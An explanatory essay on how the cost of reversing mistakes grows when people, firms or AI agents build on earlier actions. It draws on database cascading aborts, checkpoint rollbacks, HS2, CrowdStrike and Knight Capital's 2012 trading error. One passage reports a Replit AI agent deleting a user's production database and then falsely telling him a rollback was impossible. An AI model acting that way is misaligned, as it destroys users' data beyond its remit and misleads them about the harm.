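# Commitment cascades and the growing cost of reversing many agents' actions

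## What makes an action costly to reverse?

A commitment cascade is a series of actions in which later agents copy or rely on earlier actions, making those earlier actions harder to reverse. The agents may be people, firms or AI systems. For example, a trader's mistaken order moves a price and other traders buy at that price, or a program writes a wrong figure into a database and other programs calculate with it. Whoever finds the mistake then has to repair the later trades or calculations as well. "Commitment cascade" is not an established term in any field, though database engineers, economists, psychologists and market regulators have all studied parts of the problem. Researchers on multi-agent systems use "commitment" more narrowly. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) uses it to mean one agent's promise to another to bring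 about some result if a condition holds. A cascade doesn't require a promise, only that one agent acts on what another has done.

### Four classes of action

The simpler case is a single agent. Suppose an AI assistant misreads a date while arranging a visit to a client. It checks the calendar, changes the day in a shared itinerary file, books a train ticket, emails the client and pays for a meeting room, all for the wrong day. Its user notices an hour later. Checking the calendar changed nothing, so it needs no repair. The assistant can restore the file if somebody kept a copy. The rail company will cancel the ticket but keep a fee. The client has already read the email, so the assistant can only send a correction. The payment has left the account, and the assistant can't get it back.

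*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into four classes that fit these cases. It classifies each action by its effect on the outside world and sets aside the agent's own memory, which the operator can always roll back.

| Class | Definition | Examples | Cost of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file, querying a database | None |
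| Reversible | A second action cancels the first exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it | Usually small |
| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Correcting an email, cancelling a booking for a fee | Always above zero |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Settling a payment, deleting unique data without a backup | Full repair is impossible |

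The name of the first class, "idempotent," is slightly misleading. Mathematicians call an operation idempotent when doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, so switching a setting to "on" is idempotent even though it changes something. Zhai and colleagues use the term more strictly, for actions with no outside effect at all.

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, already separated database actions that nobody needs to undo from those that a system can and must undo after a failure, and both from "real" actions such as dispensing cash. Gray took the remedy for a completed mistake from bookkeeping. Accountants add a compensating entry rather than alter the books, just as an employer who has underpaid someone makes a second payment.

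The classes leave room for argument, and sources disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, also call any intended delivery of content to outsiders irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message. Vanlightly observes in *Remediation* that once someone has read an email, that can't be undone. But calling an action "compensable" means that the repair is acceptable to somebody for some purpose, and the purpose varies. A second email fully repairs a mistake about a meeting day but does nothing to repair a leak of salaries. The class therefore depends on the circumstances of the action, and a label fixed to the email tool will sometimes be wrong.

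For such cases, Waghmare and Sufi add a "hard to recover" class, which covers actions whose repair needs another person, an outside process or an amount of effort with no limit known in advance. The payment for the meeting room fits this class better than "irreversible" if the room's owner might agree to return the money. *POLAR* (2026) gives each action a reversibility score instead of sorting actions into classes.

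Zhai and colleagues also measure the reversibility of a whole task by its reversibility ratio, which is the share of the available tools that fall in the first two classes. They infer that a run of *n* actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × *n* actions with an unavoidable reversal cost. That follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. Waghmare and Sufi, in a draft registry of 536 tools, label 115 irreversible, about a fifth. Anthropic sampled 998,481 actual tool calls and found that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The two figures come from different tools and different judges, but a gap that wide suggests that the share of an agent's tools that are irreversible is a poor guide to how often it takes irreversible actions.

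### When an exact undo is possible

For exact restoration Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions:

1. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An assistant's change to a client's itinerary file is easy to reverse if an old version exists, the assistant has permission to overwrite the new one, and the client has not opened it. A log of everything the assistant did might preserve the old version without giving the assistant that permission or preventing the client from opening the new one.

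The agent that made the mistake may also misjudge whether the conditions for reversing it hold. Vanlightly recounts how an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted user Jason Lemkin's production database and then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and recovered the data. An undo button can lead to the opposite error if users expect it to reverse more than it can. The interface in *Task-State Governance* (2026) guards against this by previewing which steps a rollback would restore and marking the effects that it cannot compensate for automatically.

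The cost also depends on what is being reversed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on AI agents with lasting memory, distinguishes between rolling back the agent's stored facts, a half-finished task, and an outside effect such as a payment. Only 27 of the works offer any of these, and rollback of outside effects is the rarest. If the user erases the assistant's memory of emailing the client, the email is still in the client's inbox.

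### What a reversal costs

Zhai and colleagues put a price on changing course midway. If an agent has taken *n* steps and returns to the end of step *k*, then

adaptation cost = compensation + abandoned work (steps *k* + 1 to *n*)

Suppose the assistant has taken ten steps at £2 each, and the wrong day first appeared at step 4. Going back to the end of step 3 discards seven steps, worth £14. If the rail company charges £15 to cancel the ticket, the total cost of reversal is £29. Starting over would also discard three sound steps.

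One argument is that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what its user now wants, better planning cannot avoid the first term of the reversal cost. A better planner cannot unsend an email, for example. Only a change in the tools or the order of work helps, such as a booking service that accepts cancellations or a rule that leaves payment until last. The argument is secure because it follows almost directly from the definitions, but it establishes only that the cost is above zero, not how large it is.

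The formula also leaves things out. The client may have turned down other work for the wrong day, and that loss appears in neither term. Waghmare and Sufi make the related point that a compensable action can do serious harm before any compensation arrives. And where an irreversible action conflicts with the user's wishes, the theory returns "impossible" instead of a price. People in that position usually settle for less than a full repair and live with the remainder, so a usable account needs a term for it. The full reversal cost is then

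reversal cost = compensation + abandoned work + harm to third parties + residue

where residue is whatever remains after every available repair. The terms can overlap if one is careless. If the assistant's user pays the client for the lost day, the payment counts as compensation, and only the loss that it fails to cover counts as harm. Residue can be trivial, and for compensation to succeed somebody has to decide how much of it is tolerable. It can also be the largest item and have no market price, as with a disclosed secret.

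### Sunk cost, reversal cost and stopping cost

Three kinds of cost are easy to confuse when a project goes wrong. Sunk cost is past spending that cannot be recovered. Stopping cost is the cost of halting work and leaving things as they are, such as cancellation charges, idle workers, and making a site safe. Reversal cost is the cost of getting from that stopped state to an acceptable one. Only stopping cost and reversal cost are relevant to deciding what to do next.

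Abandoned work adds to the reversal cost only if somebody has to do the useful part of it again. Zhai and colleagues call abandoned work "the sunk cost of discarded steps", and the £14 that the assistant spent on its seven discarded steps is gone whatever its user decides. If only three of those steps need repeating, the reversal cost should include £6 for them.

Cancelling part of High Speed Two (HS2), a British railway project, left a large sunk cost but a much smaller cost of reversal. In October 2023 the government cancelled Phase 2, the line beyond Birmingham. The National Audit Office's *HS2* (2024) puts spending on the whole programme by March 2024 at £30.1 billion, of which £27.8 billion went on Phase 1 (both in 2019 prices), leaving about £2.3 billion for everything else. Some of the money is recoverable, because the programme had spent £592 million on land and about 1,000 properties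 along the Phase 2 route, which the government intends to sell. Closing the sites and restoring the land would take three years and cost up to £100 million in 2024 prices. The cost was that low because contractors had drilled boreholes and moved gas pipes but had not begun substantive construction. The figure covers only work on the sites, not harm to other people, so it is a minimum for the cost of reversal. The closure was still under way when the National Audit Office (2026) reviewed the project again.

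Stopping a project partway can cost more than finishing it, as Phase 1 of the HS2 railway shows. When the planned railway was shortened, the Department for Transport's principle was to halt any work no longer needed, unless halting it or changing plans would cost more than finishing it. Builders will therefore complete every platform at Birmingham Curzon Street station, although the HS2 programme will not bring all of them into use.

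A faulty software update in July 2024 was easy to stop but very hard to reverse. CrowdStrike, a security software firm, released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update was routine, so little money had gone into it, and computers that came online after the withdrawal were safe. But Windows machines that had already received the file had crashed, and the withdrawal did not restore them. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that Microsoft counted 8.5 million of these machines. GeekWire described the fix as starting a machine in safe mode and deleting the file.

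Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights because of CrowdStrike's faulty update. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta expected to lose $380 million in revenue, mainly through refunds and compensation to customers, and estimated another $170 million in costs for passengers' expenses and crews. CrowdStrike could stop the mistake, but nearly all of the cost of reversing it fell on others.

### What a collective adds

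So far, the assistant's mistake has affected only the assistant, its user and a few counterparties. Now suppose that the client moves a board meeting because of the wrong email, and the client's caterer buys food for the new day. A colleague adds hotel details to the itinerary file. The owner of the meeting room spends the payment on repairs. Each of these people has acted sensibly, but each has made the original mistake harder to reverse.

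Database researchers have a precise version of this. A transaction is a group of operations that a database treats as a unit. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) call transactions that have read the results of a transaction *T* its dependent transactions. To remove *T*, the database can cancel it and every transaction that depended on it, directly or indirectly, which can force "uncontrollably many transactions" to abort. Or it can compensate for *T* and leave the dependent transactions in place.

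Their example of the second way is a customer who returns goods to a shop. The shop gives a refund or store credit, but the sale had already triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. Somebody must decide whether to cancel the order and whether to remove the name. The records end up consistent but may differ from what they would have been without the sale. Successful repairs in a group of agents usually end this way.

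When others depend on a change, the conditions for exact restoration can also fail. The caterer has acted on the change, so the third condition no longer holds. The assistant's user has the authority to rewrite the itinerary but not to make the caterer's supplier take back the food. Even the file, the easiest item on the list, is no longer safe to restore, because putting back the saved version would delete the colleague's hotel details. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this effect in every trial where someone had edited the file later. An action can therefore change class after the agent has taken it. Anthropic's 0.8% figure cannot account for such changes, because Anthropic analyzed each tool call in isolation.

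Repairing a collective's mistake therefore takes a record of who relied on what, as well as a copy of the earlier state. A designed system can keep such a record. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the agents' commitments form a graph, and when one commitment ends, the agents close or release those that supported it. Traders in a market, or AI systems belonging to different firms, share no such graph. Keeping one is hard even inside a single database. Gray describes an early proposal to store the chain of dependencies so that a correction could reach every transaction that had used the wrong data. The bookkeeping and the expected slowness deterred most people who considered it, and Graham Wood at the University of Newcastle showed that the dependency information grows exponentially.

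## How fast does the cost grow as agents build on one another's actions?

Later actions can build on actions that already depend on a mistake, so the repair work can grow much faster than the number of original mistakes. The model below illustrates this with hypothetical numbers.

### A simple model

Suppose *n* agents each take *r* mistaken actions an hour and nobody relies on those actions. After *t* hours there are *nrt* mistaken actions. If 100 agents each take 6 an hour, there are 600 after one hour and 4,800 after eight.

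Now suppose that each mistaken action attracts dependent actions at a rate of *b* an hour, and that those attract others at the same rate. Let *N* be the number of actions that need repair. The agents add original mistakes at the rate *nr* and dependent actions at the rate *bN*, so

d*N*/d*t* = *nr* + *bN*

If *N* starts at zero, the solution is

*N*(*t*) = (*nr*/*b*)(e^(*bt*) − 1)

With *b* = 0.5, each action attracts one dependent action every two hours on average. The total is 778 after one hour and about 64,300 after eight. Dependence adds only 30% to the total in the first hour, which an operator could easily miss, but by the eighth hour it has multiplied the total by 13. Early detection therefore prevents a larger share of repairs when agents rely on one another. Finding the problem after four hours instead of eight cuts the number of repairs by 88%, compared with 50% if there is no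 dependence.

The cost of reversal can grow faster than the number of mistakes, even when no action depends on another. Suppose that undoing an action costs $1 within two hours and $20 after that, perhaps because a free cancellation period has ended. After eight hours, undoing the 1,200 recent mistakes costs $1,200, and undoing the 3,600 older ones costs $72,000. The number of mistakes has grown eightfold since the end of the first hour, while the total cost has grown 122-fold, from $600 to $73,200.

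| Hours until detection | Actions, no dependence | Actions, *b* = 0.5 | Cost, no dependence | Cost, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 778 | $600 | $778 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 2,062 | $1,200 | $2,062 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 7,667 | $25,200 | $46,800 |
| 8 | 4,800 | 64,300 | $73,200 | $499,500 |

At eight hours, dependence multiplies the number of actions by 13 but the cost of reversing them by only about 7. Most actions in a growing cascade are recent, with 64% less than two hours old, against 25% without dependence. This limits the cost only if recent actions are easy to undo. If the dependent actions are payments that nobody can reverse, being recent doesn't lower the cost.

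The results are also very sensitive to *b*, so forecasts from this model are unreliable without a good measurement of it. Halving *b* to 0.25 reduces the eight-hour total to about 15,300, and doubling it to 1 raises the total to nearly 1.8 million.

### When growth levels off

The hourly model assumes that an action goes on attracting dependent actions forever. Most actions don't. Traders stop reacting to an old price, and nobody plans around last week's itinerary. It is then easier to count by generation. If each action attracts *k* dependent actions over its whole life, one original mistake leads on average to

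1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

actions in total, provided that *k* is below 1. With *k* = 0.8 the total settles at 5, the original and four dependent actions. With *k* = 0.9 it is 10, and with *k* = 0.99 it is 100. At 1 or above, the average total keeps growing.

The two versions of the model are compatible. If an action attracts 0.5 dependent actions an hour and stops attracting them after 1.6 hours, *k* is 0.8. The 4,800 original mistakes in the eight-hour example then lead to at most 24,000 actions on average, instead of 64,300 and rising.

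These are averages, and single chains vary a lot. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) notes that a chain starting from one event is certain to die out if *k* is 1 or less, but has some chance of growing without end if *k* is above 1. A collective with *k* above 1 can therefore make many mistakes whose effects die out before it makes one whose effects keep growing, so a good record so far is weak evidence that *k* is low.

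Filimonov and Sornette estimated *k* for a real market, using about 24 million price changes between 1998 and 2010 in E-mini S&P 500 futures, which are contracts on an index of American shares. They fitted a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Here *k* is the share of events that earlier events triggered. That share rose from about 30% in 1998 to more than 70% from 2007, so the total number of price changes for each one with an outside cause rose from about 1.4 to more than 3.3.

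The size of that rise is uncertain. Filimonov and Sornette fitted their model to windows of 10 to 30 minutes. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) reproduces the rise with a fixed window but argues for a measure that accounts for the time scale, and a review, *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), mentions a continuing debate about the best estimator. Also, most of the price changes were not mistakes. Filimonov and Sornette's study does show that one can try to measure a collective's *k*, and that it can change a good deal within a decade.

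Researchers have begun similar measurements on AI agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) measured the share of agents in a team that adopted an error planted in the first agent's instructions. When the agents worked in sequence, the share rose in steps as the work passed from one agent to the next. But errors can also fade along a chain. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) defines an amplification factor for a chain of agents, which is below one when factual errors fade overall.

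Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict which of these would happen. They measured how agents responded to errors in their inputs and used the results to predict how errors would spread through six types of multi-agent workflow. Their predicted ranking of the test conditions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. A designer may therefore be able to learn something about *k* before putting agents together. However, these experiments concern errors in agents' answers, not actions taken because of those errors, such as spending money or deleting a file.

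Growth also slows as fewer intact records remain. Suppose the 100 agents share 10,000 records, and damaging a spoiled record again adds no repair work. Multiplying both growth rates by the share of records still intact gives 744 spoiled records after one hour, close to the earlier 778, but only about 9,030 after eight hours.

Netting can also reduce how much has to be reversed. If a faulty program buys 1,000 shares and sells 900 of them, its owner has only 100 left to sell, but still bears the fees and losses on the trades. Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software sent a flood of unintended orders in 2012, had to unwind net holdings of this kind. Netting works only where one item can replace another, so it doesn't help with wrong emails sent to two clients.

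### Cascading aborts

Database engineers encountered the chain of dependent repairs decades ago and found ways to prevent it. A transaction's effects become permanent when it commits and are erased when it aborts. A database runs many transactions at once, so one may read a value that another has written but not yet committed.

Suppose that three AI agents at a wholesaler share a database. The first mistakenly changes the cost of a part from $10 to $1. Before it commits the change, the second reads the $1 and sets a selling price of $2. The third reads the selling price and writes a quotation of $1,000 for 500 parts. The first agent then notices its mistake and aborts, and the database restores the cost to $10. The second agent's transaction has to abort too, because it used a cost that was never committed. So does the third's, because it used that selling price, although the third agent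 never read the cost. *Schedule Properties*, a set of lecture slides from the University of New South Wales, gives a similar three-transaction example in which the first and last transactions share no data.

*The Problem*, the opening chapter of a database textbook by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, calls this a cascading abort. The situation is worse if the second agent has already committed, because the database must then either keep a selling price based on a cost that never existed or undo committed work that was supposed to be permanent. The chapter sets out three increasingly demanding rules.

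| Rule | Restriction on each transaction | Result for the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | It commits only after every transaction whose values it read | The database can abort all three transactions, but the cascade still happens |
| Cascadeless | It reads only committed values | The second agent waits, so only the first transaction aborts |
| Strict | It neither reads nor overwrites uncommitted values | The database can also restore old values safely |

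The strict rule prevents a problem that can arise even when no agent has read the mistaken value. Suppose the first agent mistakenly changes the cost from $10 to $1, and the second agent, without reading the $1, overwrites it with the correct new cost, $12. If the first agent aborts and the database restores the value from before its change, $10 replaces the correct $12. If the second agent then aborts too, the database restores the mistaken $1. Under the strict rule, the second agent can't write until the first has finished, so the saved value is always sound.

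All three rules work only if the database records every dependency. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman describe a user who reads the output of an unfinished transaction and types something based on it into another transaction. If the first transaction aborts, the second should too, but the database can't detect the link between them. They propose holding back output until the transaction commits. That fails when the transaction needs an answer from the user halfway through, because the user has to see some output before replying. AI agents create the same hidden dependencies when they ask people questions or read one another's messages outside the database.

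Waiting also measurably reduces performance. *Releasing Locks As Early As You Can* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2021) presents Bamboo, a protocol that lets transactions read some uncommitted values and tracks the resulting dependencies. Bamboo performed up to four times as well as the best conventional protocol on TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates orders and payments, and up to 19 times as well on an artificial workload where every transaction needed the same record. However, one abort could bring down as many transactions as were running at the time. Reading early was usually still worthwhile, because many of the aborted transactions would otherwise have spent that time in a queue. When few transactions competed for the same records, there was little waiting to avoid, and Bamboo could run about 10% slower.

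Guo and colleagues also derive a condition for early reading to pay. If *N* transactions run at once and each locks *K* of the database's *D* records, their model predicts a gain whenever

*N*²*K*⁴/(2*D*²) < 1/(*K* + 1)

For 100 transactions that each lock 16 of 100 million records, the left side is about 0.00000003 and the right side about 0.06, so the model predicts a clear gain from early reading. With only 10,000 records, the left side rises to 3.3 and the model no longer guarantees a gain. The formula counts only cascades that begin with a deadlock, in which transactions wait for one another in a circle until the database aborts one. Cascades that begin with a wrong value would waste more computing time. The calculation also assumes that an abort wastes only computing time, so it is of little use for agents that email clients or pay suppliers.

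Holding back results until a transaction finishes works well when it lasts a fraction of a second. But an agent may spend hours arranging a trip, and making every other agent wait that long is often impractical. Designers of long tasks therefore tend to plan for repairs and let other agents see unfinished work. Sagas, for example, pair each step of a task with a compensating action.

### The domino effect

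Agents that share no database but send one another messages face a related problem. Each can save copies of its state, called checkpoints, and return to one after a failure. But if an agent returns to a checkpoint from before it sent a message, the receiver must also return to one from before the message arrived. Otherwise the receiver would have a record of a message that nobody had sent. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) explain in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* how these rollbacks can force every process back to its starting state, however many checkpoints it has saved. They trace this "domino effect" to Brian Randell's 1975 paper *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*.

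Suppose agents A, B and C start work at 9:00. A saves checkpoints at 9:40 and 10:50, B at 10:05 and 11:15, and C at 10:20 and 11:30. C fails at noon.

| Step | Agent | Returns to | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 11:30 | It failed at noon |
| 2 | B | 11:15 | It received a message from C at 11:40 |
| 3 | A | 10:50 | It received a message from B at 11:20 |
| 4 | C | 10:20 | It received a message from A at 11:00 |
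| 5 | B | 10:05 | It received a message from C at 10:30 |
| 6 | A | 9:40 | It received a message from B at 10:10 |
| 7 | C | 9:00 | It received a message from A at 9:50 |
| 8 | B | 9:00 | It received a message from C at 9:20 |
| 9 | A | 9:00 | It received a message from B at 9:30 |

C's latest checkpoint was only half an hour old, but the three agents lost a total of nine hours of work. If all three had saved a checkpoint at 11:30, with no messages in transit, they would have lost a total of an hour and a half.

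Processes have to coordinate to save at the same moment. In the simplest method that Elnozahy and colleagues describe, a coordinator signals every process to take a checkpoint. Each process stops work, clears its message channels, saves a tentative checkpoint and reports back. Once all have reported, the coordinator signals them to make the new checkpoints permanent and delete the old ones, and work resumes. This method pauses work at every checkpoint and also delays any output that leaves the system. A cash machine, for example, can't take back money it has dispensed, so the processes need a new joint checkpoint before it pays out.

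Some methods have lower overhead. One checkpoints only the initiator and the processes that have exchanged messages with it, directly or through others, since the last checkpoint. Another lets each process save its state at any time but forces an extra checkpoint when the pattern of messages could make existing ones useless. In *An Analysis of Communication-Induced Checkpointing*, Alvisi, Elnozahy and colleagues tested this second method with a prototype and simulations and found that it scaled poorly as the number of processes grew.

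These methods protect best against crashes, which are obvious at once. Elnozahy and colleagues assume that a failing process stops. A mistaken agent keeps working, and if nobody notices before the next joint checkpoint, the only saved state will contain the mistake. Replaying a log of past messages, another common way to recover from a crash, would reproduce it. A collective that is slow to detect mistakes therefore needs to keep joint checkpoints older than its detection delay, and has to discard all the work done since the one it returns to.

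### Does delay always raise the cost?

Software engineers have long believed that a mistake found late is far more expensive to fix than one found early. The usual explanation is that later work depends on earlier work, so correcting one wrong sentence in the requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation. The best-known evidence is a curve in Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, based on large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. In large projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before the software reached its users, but the curve was flatter for small projects.

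Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found little evidence for this belief. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's book or related work. They found only nine sources with data from real projects, and often could not get the underlying figures. One table in the literature listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used data from several real projects, and some of the others were invented examples. Some of the real data went against the belief. At NASA's Johnson Space Flight Center, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

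Menzies and colleagues examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, with more than 47,000 recorded defects. They compared how long defects took to fix according to the phase in which developers found them. The median times rose much less than Boehm's curve would suggest.

| Origin of the defect | Found at first review | Found in integration testing | Found in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
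| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Most of these differences were too small to be statistically significant, given how widely fix times varied. The one exception was mistakes made in planning, which took 8 minutes to fix at the first review and 24 minutes in unit testing. Slow fixes followed much the same pattern. At the 90th percentile, a requirements defect took 42 minutes to fix at the first review and 126 minutes in system testing.

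This is good evidence against a universal law, but one would expect late fixes to take little extra time in projects like these. The median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method built around frequent reviews and developed by the employer of two of the researchers, and the developers found 44% of defects before coding began. Few colleagues had time to build much on a mistake. The study also ignored how severe the defects were, and a disaster among the worst 1% of fixes would not show up at the 90th percentile. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the effect may still occur in very large systems, or that modern tools and methods may have reduced it.

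In terms of the model, the study measured the cost of repairing one mistake and found that it need not rise from $1 to $20 over time. It did not measure how many others would rely on a mistake after release, because its data end when the customer receives the software. CrowdStrike's faulty update had already reached customers, and although each repair was simple, millions of computers needed one.

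## When can money be taken back?

A payer who has made a mistake needs somebody with the power to reverse the transfer, even though any dollar would do as repayment. Most markets and payment systems limit that power so that recipients can rely on what they receive. The same mistake can therefore cost a firm almost nothing under one set of rules and ruin it under another.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

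On 1 August 2012, software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out a flood of unintended orders. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, traced the cause of the orders in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router took in customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the exchanges. It still contained old code, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the router and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete. In July 2012, to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme that began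 on 1 August, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the other one, and nobody checked.

When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74 it was short by about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them back.

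From 8:01, before any harm was done, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. At the morning's average rate, Knight's total position would have passed $2 million in about a second. But Knight hadn't linked the limit or its position-monitoring tool to order entry. The tool relied on people watching it, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

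The exchange also noticed and contacted Knight within minutes of the opening, according to *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced. By the third minute, trading in all NYSE stocks was 116% above the previous week's average.

Most of the delay therefore came after people had noticed the problem. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too, and more parent orders set off the flood. Restoring the previous version is a common remedy for a bad update, but here the previous version contained the fault, and customers' orders now carried the setting that activated it.

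### What Knight lost, and when

Knight lost more than $460 million, about 7% of its combined long and short positions of $6.65 billion. It lost part of that money while the router was trading and part when it got rid of the positions.

Suppose a faulty program buys 1,000 shares worth $10 each. It pays $10.50 on average and pushes the price up to $11, so its owner appears to have made $500. When the buying stops and the price falls back to $10, the owner has lost $500 because the program overpaid. If the owner then has to sell quickly at $9.90, the extra $100 loss is a cost of unwinding.

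Knight's trading moved prices. The SEC found 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. The New York Times reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) that the losses appeared to have occurred when Knight resold overvalued shares at lower prices. Such a loss would show up at resale even if it had arisen earlier.

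Knight also could not easily wait for good prices. Business Standard's *Knight Capital held $7 bn of stocks due to glitch* (2012) reports that the firm had cut its holdings from about $7 billion to $4.6 billion by the end of the day. But it lacked the capital that regulators would require for it to open the next morning still holding the rest. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount.

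WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* reports that Knight later put its trading losses at $457.6 million, or $461.1 million with related costs. The first figure combines overpayment with the cost of unwinding, so we can't tell from it how much a slower sale would have saved. It also leaves out what the owners lost when Knight, to survive, gave a group of investors a 73% stake in return for $400 million.

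### Who could cancel the trades

Knight could only compensate for its trades by making opposite ones. The exchanges could undo a trade exactly, by canceling it as "clearly erroneous". Knight wanted them to cancel many of its trades, but the SEC held to its rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial Crash* (2012).

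The NYSE reviewed 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012). In those six, it cancelled only trades at least 30% away from the opening price. The cutoff for one stock was $4.68, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* (2012), so a purchase at $4.67 stood.

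Officials had been more generous a decade earlier, when they voided trades after Knight mistakenly sold a million of its own shares, according to *Knight's $440 Million Loss Sealed By New Rules* (2012), a Bloomberg story. Regulators tightened the rules after 6 May 2010, when many American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes. Schapiro (2010) told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that, after the market closed that day, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities but let many others at badly depressed prices stand, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

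Nobody trading that afternoon could have known that the cutoff for cancelling trades would be 60% below the earlier price. Suppose a share falls from $100, and a trader buys 1,000 shares at $39 and sells them to someone else at $45, making $6,000. The exchange cancels the purchase, which was 61% below the earlier price, but not the sale, which was 55% below it. The trader now owes 1,000 shares. If the price has returned to $100, buying them costs $100,000. The trader received $45,000 from the sale, so the profit has become a loss of $55,000.

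This resembles a cascading abort in a database, except that the exchange reverses the first transaction without reversing the one that depended on it. A trader who fears this outcome has a reason to stop buying in a crash, just when sellers most need buyers. From their interviews, staff at the SEC and the futures regulator concluded that uncertainty about broken trades can affect traders' readiness to buy and sell, according to a passage quoted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010).

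In September 2010 the SEC approved fixed thresholds to make the process more certain. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule of the body that oversees American brokers, still contains these:

| Trades affected | Minimum distance from the reference price |
|---|---|
| Stock priced up to $25 | 10% |
| Stock priced above $25 and up to $50 | 5% |
| Stock priced above $50 | 3% |
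| Five to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% |

Exchanges undo less of a mistake the more widely it spreads. A trade qualifies for cancellation if its price is far enough from a reference price, usually that of the last trade before the mistake. A mistaken order that moves a single $20 stock by 12% qualifies, but the same mistake across 20 stocks doesn't, because the threshold is higher when that many stocks are affected. The reason given in the FINRA rule is that the number of trades involved may make "immediate finality" necessary for an orderly market.

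The time allowed is also short. A FINRA officer should generally act within 30 minutes of learning of a trade, and no later than the start of the next trading day. When an error lasts several days, such as a misreading of how many shares a company has issued, the officer can't cancel a trade that has reached its settlement date, when shares and cash change hands.

Since October 2022, most trades during normal market hours have been ineligible for review. FINRA (2022) explained that price bands, which block trades too far from recent prices, already gave similar protection.

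### Firm rules or leniency?

A year after Knight's error, Goldman Sachs made a similar one but avoided most of the loss. The SEC (2015) found that on 20 August 2013 a software error turned about 16,000 provisional options orders into live ones and priced them all at $1. About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the opening. The exchanges later cancelled many of the trades and adjusted the prices of others. Goldman lost $38 million and could have lost $500 million without these changes, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015).

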